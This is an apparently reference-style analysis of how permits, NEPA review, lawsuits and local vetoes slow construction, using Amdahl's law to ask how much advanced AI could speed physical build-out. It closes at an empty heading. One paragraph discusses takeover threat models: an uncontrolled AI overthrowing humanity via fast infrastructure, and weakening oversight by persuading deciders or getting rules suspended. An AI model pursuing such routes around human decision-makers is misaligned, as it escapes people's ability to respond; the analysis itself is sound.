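# Permits, approvals and human coordination as limits on how fast things can be built

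## Why would a much faster mind still have to wait?

Anyone who wants to build a power station, factory or railway in a modern state needs other people's approval, usually many times. A government agency studies how the project would affect rivers and wildlife. A local authority rules on the site, and a grid company decides when a power station can connect. Neighbours may go to court. The builder has to negotiate contracts with suppliers and lenders, and someone has to find trained workers. Any of these steps can stall the project until a person or an official body acts.

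Better software draws the plans faster and a bigger crane lifts the steel faster, but neither brings forward the planning committee's next meeting. *Decision latency* is the time between asking a person or body for a decision and getting it. A planning office that answers after nine months has a decision latency of nine months, even if the officer in charge spent only two days reading the file.

*Schedule residue* is the part of a project's duration that remains after faster thinking and faster work have shortened everything they can. It overlaps with decision latency but is not the same. If an agency takes a year to decide because its staff type slowly, software can remove most of that year, so most of the delay is not residue. If a law gives the public thirty days to comment, those days are residue. So is the month that a concrete slab needs to cure, although nobody is deciding anything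 during that time.

### When an approval costs no time

Adding up all the waits in a project would overstate the delay, because many of them overlap. Suppose a power plant needs a permit that takes two years and a turbine that takes three years to arrive, and the owner applies for the permit and orders the turbine on the same day. Assembly cannot start without both and takes one more year, so the plant is ready after four years. Getting the permit on the first day would not have made the plant ready any sooner, because assembly would still have had to wait for the turbine.

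Planners handle such cases with the critical path method, which Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. The planner lists every task, notes which tasks must finish before others can start, and adds up the durations along each chain of tasks. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the *critical path* as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Its length determines the earliest date the project can finish. A task's *float* is how long it can be delayed without changing that date. In the example, the turbine and the assembly form the critical path, and the permit has a year of float.

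Suppose the permit takes five years instead of two. The plant then takes six years, the permit is on the critical path, and the turbine has two years of float. Abolishing the permit would save only two years, because the plant would still have to wait three years for the turbine. In general, removing a step on the critical path saves the length of that step or the smallest float among the chains parallel to it, whichever is less.

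Knowing that a review took four years isn't enough to tell how much it delayed the project. The delay also depends on what other work was going on during those years, and whether that work could have gone ahead without the approval. Often it could, but with some financial risk. An owner who orders a turbine before the permit arrives may end up with nowhere to install it. A bank may also refuse to lend until the permit is granted, which puts the permit back on the critical path. A very good planner could save time without making any official decide sooner, by finding more work that can safely be done during the wait.

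### Amdahl's law

A simple formula from computing applies to steps that have to follow one another. In the 1960s many engineers hoped to get faster computers by linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on managing data. This housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping alone would then limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed "is wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

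His paper contains no equations. The usual statement of Amdahl's law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole process, meaning the old duration divided by the new one. The share of the old duration that the improvement affects is p, between 0 and 1, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. If the old duration is 1, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s, so S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it can't exceed however large s becomes.

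A hypothetical ten-year project spends six years on approvals and contracting, then four years on building. Building takes 40 percent of the time, so p is 0.4.

| Change | New duration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Building goes twice as fast | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Building goes ten times as fast | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| Building is instant | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Approvals and contracting take half as long, building is unchanged | 7 years | 1.43 |
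| Building is instant, and approvals and contracting take half as long | 3 years | 3.33 |

If a project takes six years to approve and four to build, instant construction, which no technology will ever provide, would speed it up by a factor of 10/6, or about 1.7. Halving the approval time would save three years, as much as quadrupling the speed of construction. Some of the approval time may not be necessary, either. If one of the six years goes on writing documents that a machine could produce in an afternoon, five remain and the maximum speed-up rises to 2.

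Several writers have carried the argument over to AI. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied Amdahl's law to scientific progress and listed regulation, peer review and the safety certification of aircraft among the bottlenecks, alongside experiments and capital. Powerful AI, in his view, mainly addresses only some of them. Economists have a version that allows for substitution, so that a surplus of one thing can partly make up for a shortage of another. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, the most research capacity an economy could reach with unlimited computing power is

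L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily output from one task replaces output from another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. With σ at zero, nothing replaces anything, and the expression becomes L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling again. With σ at 0.5 and 40 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 2.8 times L instead of 1.7. A legally required permit sits close to the zero end: no amount of extra engineering makes up for a missing signature, unless the builder can find a design or a site that does not need one.

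Amdahl's law should not be pushed too far, because it describes a job of fixed size. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that on larger problems the sequential part can become negligible, and large numbers of processors are then very efficient. Permits can work similarly. If a hearing takes as long for a small plant as for one ten times the size, a builder who must wait six years anyway can apply for the larger one. It would start producing on the same date as the small plant but produce much more.

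The other reason is that the steps in a single project depend on one another, so speeding up some of them does not remove the wait for the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century of technological progress within a decade, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science can advance quickly while drug trials remain slow. That is a fair point about technology as a whole, but a breakthrough in mathematics does not get a project's substation connected. Even they expect good decisions to remain "bottlenecked by the speed of human brains and pace of institutional schedules".

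### Five kinds of waiting

"Approval time" covers different kinds of waiting that have little in common. The table separates five kinds, using this reference's own classification. A single permit can involve all five.

| Kind of waiting | Everyday example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on documents | A family collects payslips and bank statements for a mortgage application | The file is complete |
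| Queueing | A learner driver waits for a free slot to take the test | Earlier cases clear |
| Deliberation | School governors want another meeting before they vote on a merger | The people with the power to decide make up their minds |
| Contest | A neighbour appeals against a house extension | The objector wins, loses, settles or gives up |
| Waits fixed by law | A couple who have given notice of their marriage wait out the legal period | The date arrives |

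Faster thinking helps most clearly with documents, but its effect on queues depends on who has it. If applicants think faster and examiners do not, examiners receive more applications than before but can't process them any faster, so the queue grows. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar problem in software. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company warns that human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It reports that this kind of shift has already happened in computer security, where one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks and the hard part became patching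 them in time.

Anthropic has responded by having an automated reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company tested the tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, though this is the company's own figure for its own product. A firm can change how it reviews its own code whenever it likes, but an applicant for a building permit can't change how the agency reviews applications, even with very capable software.

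Deliberation and disputes depend on what people believe, want and are willing to trade, so a machine that persuades or bargains well might shorten them. Opinions differ on how much. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects other limits to hold intelligence back at first, and intelligence to increasingly find ways around them. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, rates legal and institutional constraints as more binding than he does. But an official who fully agrees with an application may still be unable to shorten a wait fixed by law. Somebody with the authority to change or suspend the rule has to do so.

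### Why the question matters for advanced AI

People who expect AI to overtake human thinking disagree about how soon it would then produce factories, power plants and weapons. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. Before that loop closes, they expect a stage in which AI directs human workers. This stage needs no new robots, so it could in principle come quickly, but they write that in practice it "will depend on human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They call the note rough and write little more about these factors. They estimate that robots might at first double in number in about a year, based on what factories produce relative to the value of their equipment and on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. Neither calculation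 includes time for approvals. Ten yearly doublings would multiply the starting stock by about a thousand, but if every doubling required a two-year wait for permits before a year of building, ten years would multiply it by about ten. Actual growth could fall anywhere between these figures, because a builder may be able to apply for the next site's permits while building on the current one, so that some or all of the wait causes no delay.

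The speed of the build-up affects who ends up with power. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if it is fast, a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. An AI system out of human control could also overthrow humanity sooner, since many of the ways it might do so require new physical infrastructure. If construction has to wait for slow human decisions, whoever first has superior AI gains physical power more slowly, and rivals and governments have longer to respond. This protection weakens if the leader can persuade the people who decide, build where fewer of them have a say, or get a government to suspend the rules. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to suspend them.

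## How long does environmental review take, and is it what holds projects up?

Arguments about slow building in the United States often focus on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. The law also covers private projects that need a federal permit, cross federal land or receive federal grants. NEPA allows an agency to approve a project that its own study shows to be harmful, as long as it did the study properly.

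Agencies review projects at one of three levels.

| Level | When an agency uses it | Time allowed or usual |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely, or the agency does not know | Legal limit of one year |
| Environmental impact statement (EIS) | The agency can reasonably foresee significant effects | Legal limit of two years |

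Congress set the two limits in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, and agencies may extend them.

An EIS begins when the agency publishes a notice of intent. The agency then decides what the study will cover and writes a draft that compares the project with alternatives. Traditionally, members of the public comment on the draft, and the agency answers them in a final statement. The last document is the record of decision, in which the agency approves or rejects the project and sets conditions. Federal regulations long required at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision.

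### Two years for the typical statement, far longer for some

The best figures on how long review takes come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The office measured the time from notice of intent to final statement for 1,903 environmental impact statements.

| Final statement issued | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | 2024 alone |
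|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in years | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Share finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% | 41% |

A few statements take far longer than the median, which raises the mean. Over the whole period, agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median time from notice of intent to record of decision was 2.5 years for 2021 to 2024, while the mean was 3.8 years, so critics and defenders of NEPA can each cite a correct figure that supports their position.

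The measured time runs from the notice of intent to the final statement, which comes before the decision. A developer may have spent months or years on surveys, design and talks with the agency before the notice. An agency with a two-year limit also has a reason to do more of the work before it publishes the notice, which would shorten the measured time but not the total wait. The median gap between the final statement and the decision was 2.8 months, well over the required 30 days, and the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that something other than its own regulations was delaying decisions after the analysis was complete.

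The figures also omit unfinished reviews and supplemental statements, which agencies write when an earlier study needs more work. The council's method would therefore leave out the second round of review for the R-Project, a power line across the Nebraska Sandhills that the state's public power utility planned in 2012. Opponents defeated the project's first wildlife permit in court, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) did not release a final supplemental statement for the second attempt until January 2026.

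The 2023 law can't explain all of the fall in the median, which began well before it, from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies had also started many of the recently finished statements before Congress acted. A later report to Congress by the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) counted missed deadlines between June 2023 and June 2025. Agencies reported missing 153 deadlines for assessments, 85 of them at the Army Corps of Engineers, and only two for impact statements. The low count for impact statements is weak evidence that agencies are meeting those deadlines, because a statement begun after the law passed had barely reached its two-year limit when the count ended, and agencies reported voluntarily.

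### What 120,000 documents add

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examines all three levels of review. It was written for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon energy, and draws on more than 120,000 NEPA documents from 60,000 reviews, which a federal laboratory assembled for a project on AI in permitting. Software sorted the documents by technology and type of review, with at least 90 percent accuracy on the items the laboratory checked. The dates came from the text of the documents.

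Of roughly 32,000 energy-related NEPA reviews, 91 percent were categorical exclusions. This doesn't prove that NEPA rarely slows energy projects, because a research grant and a giant solar farm each count as one review. Zapatka and Landau caution that many exclusions cover administrative tasks and that a few major projects can matter far out of proportion to their number. Larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get a full environmental impact statement.

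The median impact statement for low-carbon technologies took 2.75 years from start to decision, and the median for solar was 1.75 years. These durations are somewhat uncertain because many documents lacked usable dates. The analysis gives a median of 10 months for all low-carbon assessments in one place and 421 days for standard assessments in another. The two figures probably come from different subsets.

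Agencies may be able to save time by studying a whole programme or region once and then writing shorter reviews for each site, a practice called tiering. The median site-specific statement took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one. The samples are small, and the comparison leaves out the time spent on the broad study. But if the agency finishes that study before a developer proposes a project, the study doesn't add to the project's schedule.

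Zapatka and Landau have so far been able to measure only how document length changed after the 2023 reforms. Congress limited the main text of an environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals. The median energy statement fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law, while the length of assessments hardly changed. About 35 percent of statements still ran past 300 pages. The analysis left out appendices, which don't count towards the limit, so agencies may have moved some material there instead of cutting it.

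All these figures predate the permitting Act that became law on 3 December 2026.

### The dispute over cause

Critics of NEPA complain that reviews take years and that much of the work is defensive. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to study every effect an opponent might raise, because a court can send back a statement that missed something, but nobody is penalized for including too much. Such suits can succeed. In Montana, ranchers and environmental groups stopped the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in 2023 with a suit over inadequate analysis, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Lawsuit challenges Bull Mountains coal mine expansion* (2026).

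In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on NEPA reviews. If defensive writing is a large part of the problem, reviews should eventually get shorter as a result. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* describes how federal agencies have since written similar language into their own rules. The Interior Department also now lets permit applicants write reviews themselves. The council's figures end in 2024, too early to show any effect of these changes.

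Defenders of the law say that critics are wrong to blame it for delays. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* summarises a review of more than 40 studies and reports. The organisation campaigns for strong regulation, but the evidence it cites is worth taking seriously. A 2011 Congressional Research Service report found that, depending on the agency, factors outside the NEPA process caused delays 68 to 84 percent of the time. A 2023 study of more than ten years of Forest Service data found that environmental assessments and impact statements took up about a fifth of total planned implementation time. The center blames delays on tight budgets, poor coordination between authorities, project-specific factors and the requirements of other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act.

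Both figures give only limited support to the center's view. The first seems to count occasions rather than months, so a missing signature could count as much as a complete redesign. The second comes from an agency that manages forests, and the share could be quite different for a mine or a pipeline. If the one-fifth share is right, Amdahl's law implies that abolishing the step would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.25 at most.

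Defenders and critics of environmental review disagree partly about what counts as the cause of a delay. If a review sits untouched for a year because the agency has no biologist free, defenders blame the staffing and critics blame the requirement that created the work. Both are right, in the sense that either hiring a biologist or abolishing the review would have saved the year. The federal data can't be used to settle such cases, because the council did not deduct pauses or record who caused them. The measured length of a NEPA review therefore includes time lost when an applicant runs out of money, as well as time lost to a slow agency.

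The data also don't measure float, which is how long a review can run before it delays the project. An impact statement that took the 2024 median of 2.2 years would not delay the power plant in the earlier turbine example, but it might delay a mining company that can't move earth without the permit by most of that time. Neither the council nor the Clean Air Task Force can tell such projects apart, and Zapatka and Landau say they did not test whether NEPA caused delays.

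Other approvals can stop a project by themselves. Wind turbines taller than 200 feet need a national security review by the Defense Department, which stopped these reviews in Trump's second term. Developers and state attorneys general claim that this stalled more than 155 onshore projects (Brown, *Judge orders Pentagon to resume wind energy project reviews*). A faster NEPA process would not have helped any project waiting for this review. A judge ordered the reviews to resume in August 2026.

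On this evidence, NEPA plausibly causes serious delays for the few large projects that need a full environmental impact statement and can do little while they wait, but it is a poor explanation for slow building in general.

### Fourteen days for an assessment

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency. Three months later the Interior Department's *Alternative Arrangements for NEPA Compliance* (2025) let developers of some energy projects request a faster review. Officials should finish an environmental assessment within about 14 days of receiving a complete application, and an environmental impact statement within about 28 days of the notice of intent. The 28-day target is about 3.5 percent of the 2024 median. Oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal and hydropower projects qualify, but wind and solar projects do not.

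The department saved much of this time by leaving steps out. Officials don't have to publish a draft statement or invite comment on an assessment, and the department expected most comment periods on statements to last around ten days. The targets therefore don't show how quickly officials, or software, could produce a review that includes the old steps. Developers must still comply with other federal, state and local environmental laws.

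The first project to go through this process was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. The department approved it on 23 May 2025, 11 days after announcing the review, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities To Approve Uranium Mine*. The case was fairly easy, since this was an existing underground mine that had last operated in 1984. Even so, World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine* reports that the owner, Anfield Energy, did not break ground until 6 November, a few weeks after Utah issued the final construction permit. A company director told a local radio station that permitting had taken more than a year altogether, according to the San Juan Record's *Groundbreaking held for Velvet-Wood mine*.

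If the federal assessment had taken four months instead of 11 days, it would still have been ready before the state permit. Unless Utah was waiting for the federal decision, most of the time saved at the Interior Department probably didn't speed up the project. The company planned to start production in the second half of 2026, after building roads, pumping out the mine and reopening it.

Velvet-Wood does show that deliberation can be very short when the people in charge want the project. Under the emergency procedure, only a few senior officials may approve an application. In July 2025 the department also required Interior Secretary Doug Burgum to personally approve every wind and solar project on federal land and waters, which slowed decisions. AP's *Federal judge strikes down some Trump administration actions that have slowed clean energy projects* (2026) reports that developers sued over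 the delays and that a federal judge suspended the requirement in April 2026 while the case continued. Both rules left the decision to a few senior officials, who wanted to approve projects in the first case but not in the second.

The sign-off rule also shows how misleading the measured length of a NEPA review can be. Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*, reports that the Jackalope wind project had been in NEPA review since March 2024, and attributes such delays largely to the new layers of political scrutiny. If she is right, months spent waiting for the secretary's office are counted as environmental review. That wait cannot explain all of Jackalope's delay, because the review began more than a year before the rule was introduced.

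### The emergency approvals in court

Faster approvals have brought lawsuits, and the courts are not bound by the 14-day timetable. In July 2025 the Bureau of Land Management, part of Interior, used the emergency procedure to approve an expansion of the Wildcat oil-loading facility in Utah, a proposal it had been working on since 2023. The expansion would quadruple the amount of crude oil the site can transfer from trucks to trains, according to *Colo. County Says DOI Skirted Review For Utah Oil Project* (Goldberg, 2026). Eagle County, Colorado, which the trains would cross, sued in March 2026, challenging both the approval and the emergency procedure.

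The Bull Mountains mine is also back in court. After losing in 2023, the federal government approved the expansion under the emergency without publishing a draft statement. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *DOJ Says Emergency Justifies Montana Coal Mine Expansion* that environmental groups sued in early March 2026, and that in late November government lawyers were still asking the judge to uphold the approval. A group of states challenged the emergency declaration more broadly in May 2025 and added Interior as a defendant the following January. Riley (2026) reports in *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* that in October 2026 the judge was still considering whether to dismiss the states' case.

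In June 2026 a federal court halted construction of the R-Project while the case against it continues, according to Baird Holm's *Federal judge grants preliminary injunction halting construction of R-Line transmission project*. The court found that officials had probably broken the law by basing the project's permit on emergency provisions in the law that protects historic sites, a different shortcut from the 14- and 28-day procedure. The utility had started on some of the substations but not on any part of the line, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *A massive power line through the Sandhills won approval. It's still going nowhere for now*.

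## How do lawsuits and vetoes lengthen approvals?

A court halted the R-Project before deciding the case. A lawsuit can delay a project long before anyone wins the case, even if the permit turns out to be valid.

NEPA gives opponents no general right to sue, so they usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people with a sufficient stake ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes the stages of a case. Opponents can't challenge a draft, so the case starts only after the agency has finished. The default filing deadline was six years for a long time, but the 2026 permitting Act introduces a 150-day deadline and new limits on remedies. A judge decides the case without a jury, reading the agency's records to determine whether it acted reasonably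 and explained its decision.

Opponents who fear that construction will start before the court rules can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops work while the case continues. They have to show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

If the agency loses, the judge usually sends the study back for more work (remand). The judge may also annul the approval (vacatur), leaving the developer without a permit until the agency issues a new one. Courts have long treated vacatur as the ordinary remedy, but they sometimes leave the approval in force while the agency corrects the study. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, once did so because annulling the approval would have endangered the project's funding. The losing side can appeal, and opponents can sue again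 over the new decision.

A plan to thin about 7,000 acres of fire-prone forest in California went through most of these stages. The Forest Service approved this Smokey Project in 2012, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, and an environmental group sued in September 2013. In February 2017 a judge found the study inadequate and issued an injunction. The Forest Service supplied the missing analysis, the judge lifted the injunction in March 2018, and an appeals court upheld that decision in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site before the Forest Service had done much thinning. The case ran for almost six years and the injunction was in force for only about 13 months of it, so waiting for rulings probably delayed the project more than the injunction did.

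### Delay that never appears in court records

Fear of lawsuits also delays projects. A lender who pays for construction while a permit is being challenged in court may be left with an unfinished pipeline. If the lender waits instead, the project stops even without a court order. Meanwhile, prices can rise and contracts can expire. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, argue that even minor delays can set off a chain of such problems. The added delay is hard to measure because court databases don't record a bank's decision to wait.

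Bennon and Wilson cite firmer evidence of the defensive writing that NEPA's critics complain about. An early study of the Army Corps of Engineers found that controversial projects took more than twice as much effort to write up as uncontroversial ones. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the risk of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impacts when deciding whether a project needed a full impact statement.

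Developers also avoid lawsuits by making concessions to opponents, usually changes to the project. The planners of Boston's Big Dig, which put a highway under the city, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset its effects, and these accounted for half the cost. In Los Angeles, opponents of the Century Freeway won an injunction in 1972 and settled in 1979, but the road did not open until 1993. The freeway was originally budgeted at $500 million, and the settlement required the state to build housing expected to cost $300 million. The opponents had a strong bargaining position because they could stop the road, though a better negotiator might have settled sooner or for less money.

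### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

Ruple and Race found in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ends up in court. That figure includes the routine exclusions that make up most NEPA reviews. Bennon and Wilson looked instead at 355 large transport and energy projects whose impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 100 of them (28 percent) in court, and 89 of those cases included a NEPA claim.

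| Type of project | Number in sample | Share taken to court | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipeline | 18 | 50% or 56% | 2.1 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Power transmission | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highway | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvement | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Bennon and Wilson give both figures for pipelines. Some of these samples are very small. Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, which covers a different set of projects, puts the rate at one-third for solar and half for wind.

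The energy projects got through review faster than the highways but ended up in court more often. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of this difference to funding, since a private developer with its own money at risk may prefer to finish the study and face a suit, while a public agency can keep revising. Ruple and Race also found fewer suits where agencies had spent longer on their impact statements, so some of the time saved in a quick review may be lost later in court. Software that wrote a thorough study quickly could avoid this trade-off if thoroughness prevents suits. It would help less if long reviews prevent suits by giving people time to strike bargains.

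The measured length of a case depends heavily on where the count starts. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appellate cases from 2013 to 2022 and reports an average of 4.2 years from the publication of a review to the end of the appeal. That average includes the months before anyone sued and excludes cases that ended in the lower courts. The average for energy projects was 3.9 years. The institute describes this time as delay, but some developers keep building while a case is pending.

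In the institute's 2025 follow-up, which covered more than 1,400 cases from trial and appeals courts, the median time in legal proceedings was one year and seven months. Seven percent of projects spent more than six years in legal proceedings. For energy projects, the median time between final approval and the final court decision was three years.

Agencies won about 80 percent of the 2013–2022 appeals. In 26 percent of the rulings in the larger sample, courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise or redo its work. If that rate also held for Bennon and Wilson's projects, courts would have ordered new work on about 7 percent of them. The institute, which wants to limit NEPA litigation, concludes that suits mostly cause delay without changing the outcome.

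That claim is stronger than the data support. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that the appellate study omits cases settled without a reported opinion, some of which may have been successes for the opponents. A later post, *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), adds that settled cases may end sooner, in which case the follow-up overstates how long a typical suit lasts.

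### Courts after Seven County

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* made these suits harder to win. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved it in December 2021, but the D.C. Circuit annulled the approval, partly because the board had not studied enough of the effects of more oil drilling and refining.

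The justices reversed that decision unanimously, although three did not join the majority's reasoning and a fourth took no part (Milbank, 2025). Under the ruling, judges must accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. Agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. Judges may no longer annul an approval over a flaw in the study unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better study. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in the opinion that intrusive rulings had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take ever more time (quoted in Mondaq).

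Agencies have won more often since the Seven County decision. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* lists 12 relevant appellate rulings from the rest of 2025. Agencies won 11 and partly won the other. Subtracting these from the year's total leaves 11 outright wins in 19 rulings before the decision. The samples are too small to measure the effect precisely. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reviews dozens of trial and appellate decisions and finds that agencies had a success rate of over 80 percent. Bloomberg Government reported that only three lower courts had annulled an agency action by March 2026.

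Opponents can still win if a study is vague or one-sided. In a Washington state case described by WilmerHale, the Forest Service lost because its project maps and plan were too vague for the public to comment on. In Alaska, the agency had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that only one outcome was possible. WilmerHale expects opponents to turn to other laws, such as those protecting endangered species and historic sites, and the injunction against the R-Project rested on historic-site law. Dobkin (2025) warned in *NEPA Narrowed* that state and local laws offer further ways to challenge a project.

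A higher win rate does not make each case shorter. The Utah railway's supporters won almost three and a half years after the board approved the railway. The ruling could save more time indirectly if lenders stop waiting for the outcome of cases they expect agencies to win, and if agencies stop writing such defensive studies. Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, found that the ruling's effect on development was still untested because businesses were cautious.

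### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

Judges can also stop a project that is already half built. The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. Its developers planned to open it in late 2018 at a cost of about $3.5 billion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the pipeline |
| July 2018 | A federal appeals court annuls permission to cross about 3.5 miles of national forest |
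| October 2018 | The same court annuls an approval for stream crossings |
| October 2019 | The court suspends a finding on endangered species, and the commission stops most of the work |
| January and February 2022 | The court annuls the second forest permission and a second endangered species finding |
| 3 June 2023 | President Biden signs a law that orders the pipeline's approval |
| July 2023 | The appeals court halts work again, and the Supreme Court lets it resume on 27 July |
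| 14 June 2024 | The pipeline enters service |

The pipeline opened about five and a half years late and cost nearly $8 billion. The forest crossing made up little more than one percent of the route, but the pipeline couldn't deliver gas without it.

The 2023 law was the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which also set the new NEPA deadlines. Congress ratified the existing federal approvals, told the Army Corps to issue any missing permits within 21 days, and barred courts from reviewing them. Opponents could challenge only the law's validity, and only in the D.C. Circuit. *Congressional Mandates Trumped NEPA Lawsuits In 2023* (Farah, 2023) reports that judges did not accept NEPA claims as a reason to override Congress.

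Congress ended years of litigation over the pipeline within about two months, but the builders still needed almost another year to finish it. The pipeline's supporters got the provision into a bill that Congress had to pass to avoid a default on the national debt, an opportunity few developers have.

### Ten bodies that can each say no

A *veto point* is a person or body whose refusal or delay stops a project. Suppose ten bodies must each approve a project, and each does so with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten approve is

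0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The project will probably fail, even though each body is very likely to approve it. If a more persuasive advocate raised each body's probability of approval to 0.99, the chance that all ten approve would rise to about 90 percent.

Approval decisions are often not independent, because officials read the same studies and face the same voters. Suppose ten bodies must all approve a project, and each does so with probability 0.9. If they always made the same decision, the chance of full approval would be 90 percent. If exactly one body objected every time, and each was equally likely to be the one, the chance would be zero. The chance can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, depending on how the decisions are linked. A refusal is rarely final, since the developer can change the plans and ask again.

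A similar calculation applies to time. Suppose the developer applies to all ten bodies on the same day, and each takes one year on average. Assume also that the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that a body is equally likely to decide in any given week, however long the application has been pending. With ten applications open, the first answer comes after a tenth of a year on average. The next of the remaining nine takes another ninth of a year, and so on, until the last one takes a full year by itself. The average time until all ten have answered is

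1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.9 years

If a project needs approval from ten bodies, each with an exponentially distributed wait averaging one year, applying to them one after another would take ten years on average. If it applied to all ten at once and the waits rose and fell together perfectly, the average would be one year. No pattern of dependence between the waits can raise the average for parallel applications above about 3.3 years. These results also depend on the exponential assumption. If every body took exactly a year, all the answers to parallel applications would arrive after a year.

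In the independent case, removing one of the ten bodies saves only about five weeks, because the others are still deciding. Halving the average wait at all ten would save almost a year and a half. An AI system that could win over one planning board would therefore save far less time than one that could speed up every decision. Anyone who can block the project on their own also has a reason to hold out for more money, as landowners on the route of a power line sometimes do.

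### Towns that refuse data centres

Many data centres stand on private land and need no NEPA review, but they often need a council to rezone the site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre complex, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The veto led the developer to change the cooling design and continue the project under the county's jurisdiction.

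In the same month St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. In December the council of Chandler, Arizona, voted 7–0 against a data centre, although Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator, had lobbied for it. By early 2026 legislators in several states, New York among them, had proposed statewide pauses. A one-year moratorium may add little delay if a developer is waiting longer than that for electricity and can keep its place in line. A refusal can cause a much longer delay, because the developer has to find another site or start again with a different authority.

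### What the right to object is worth

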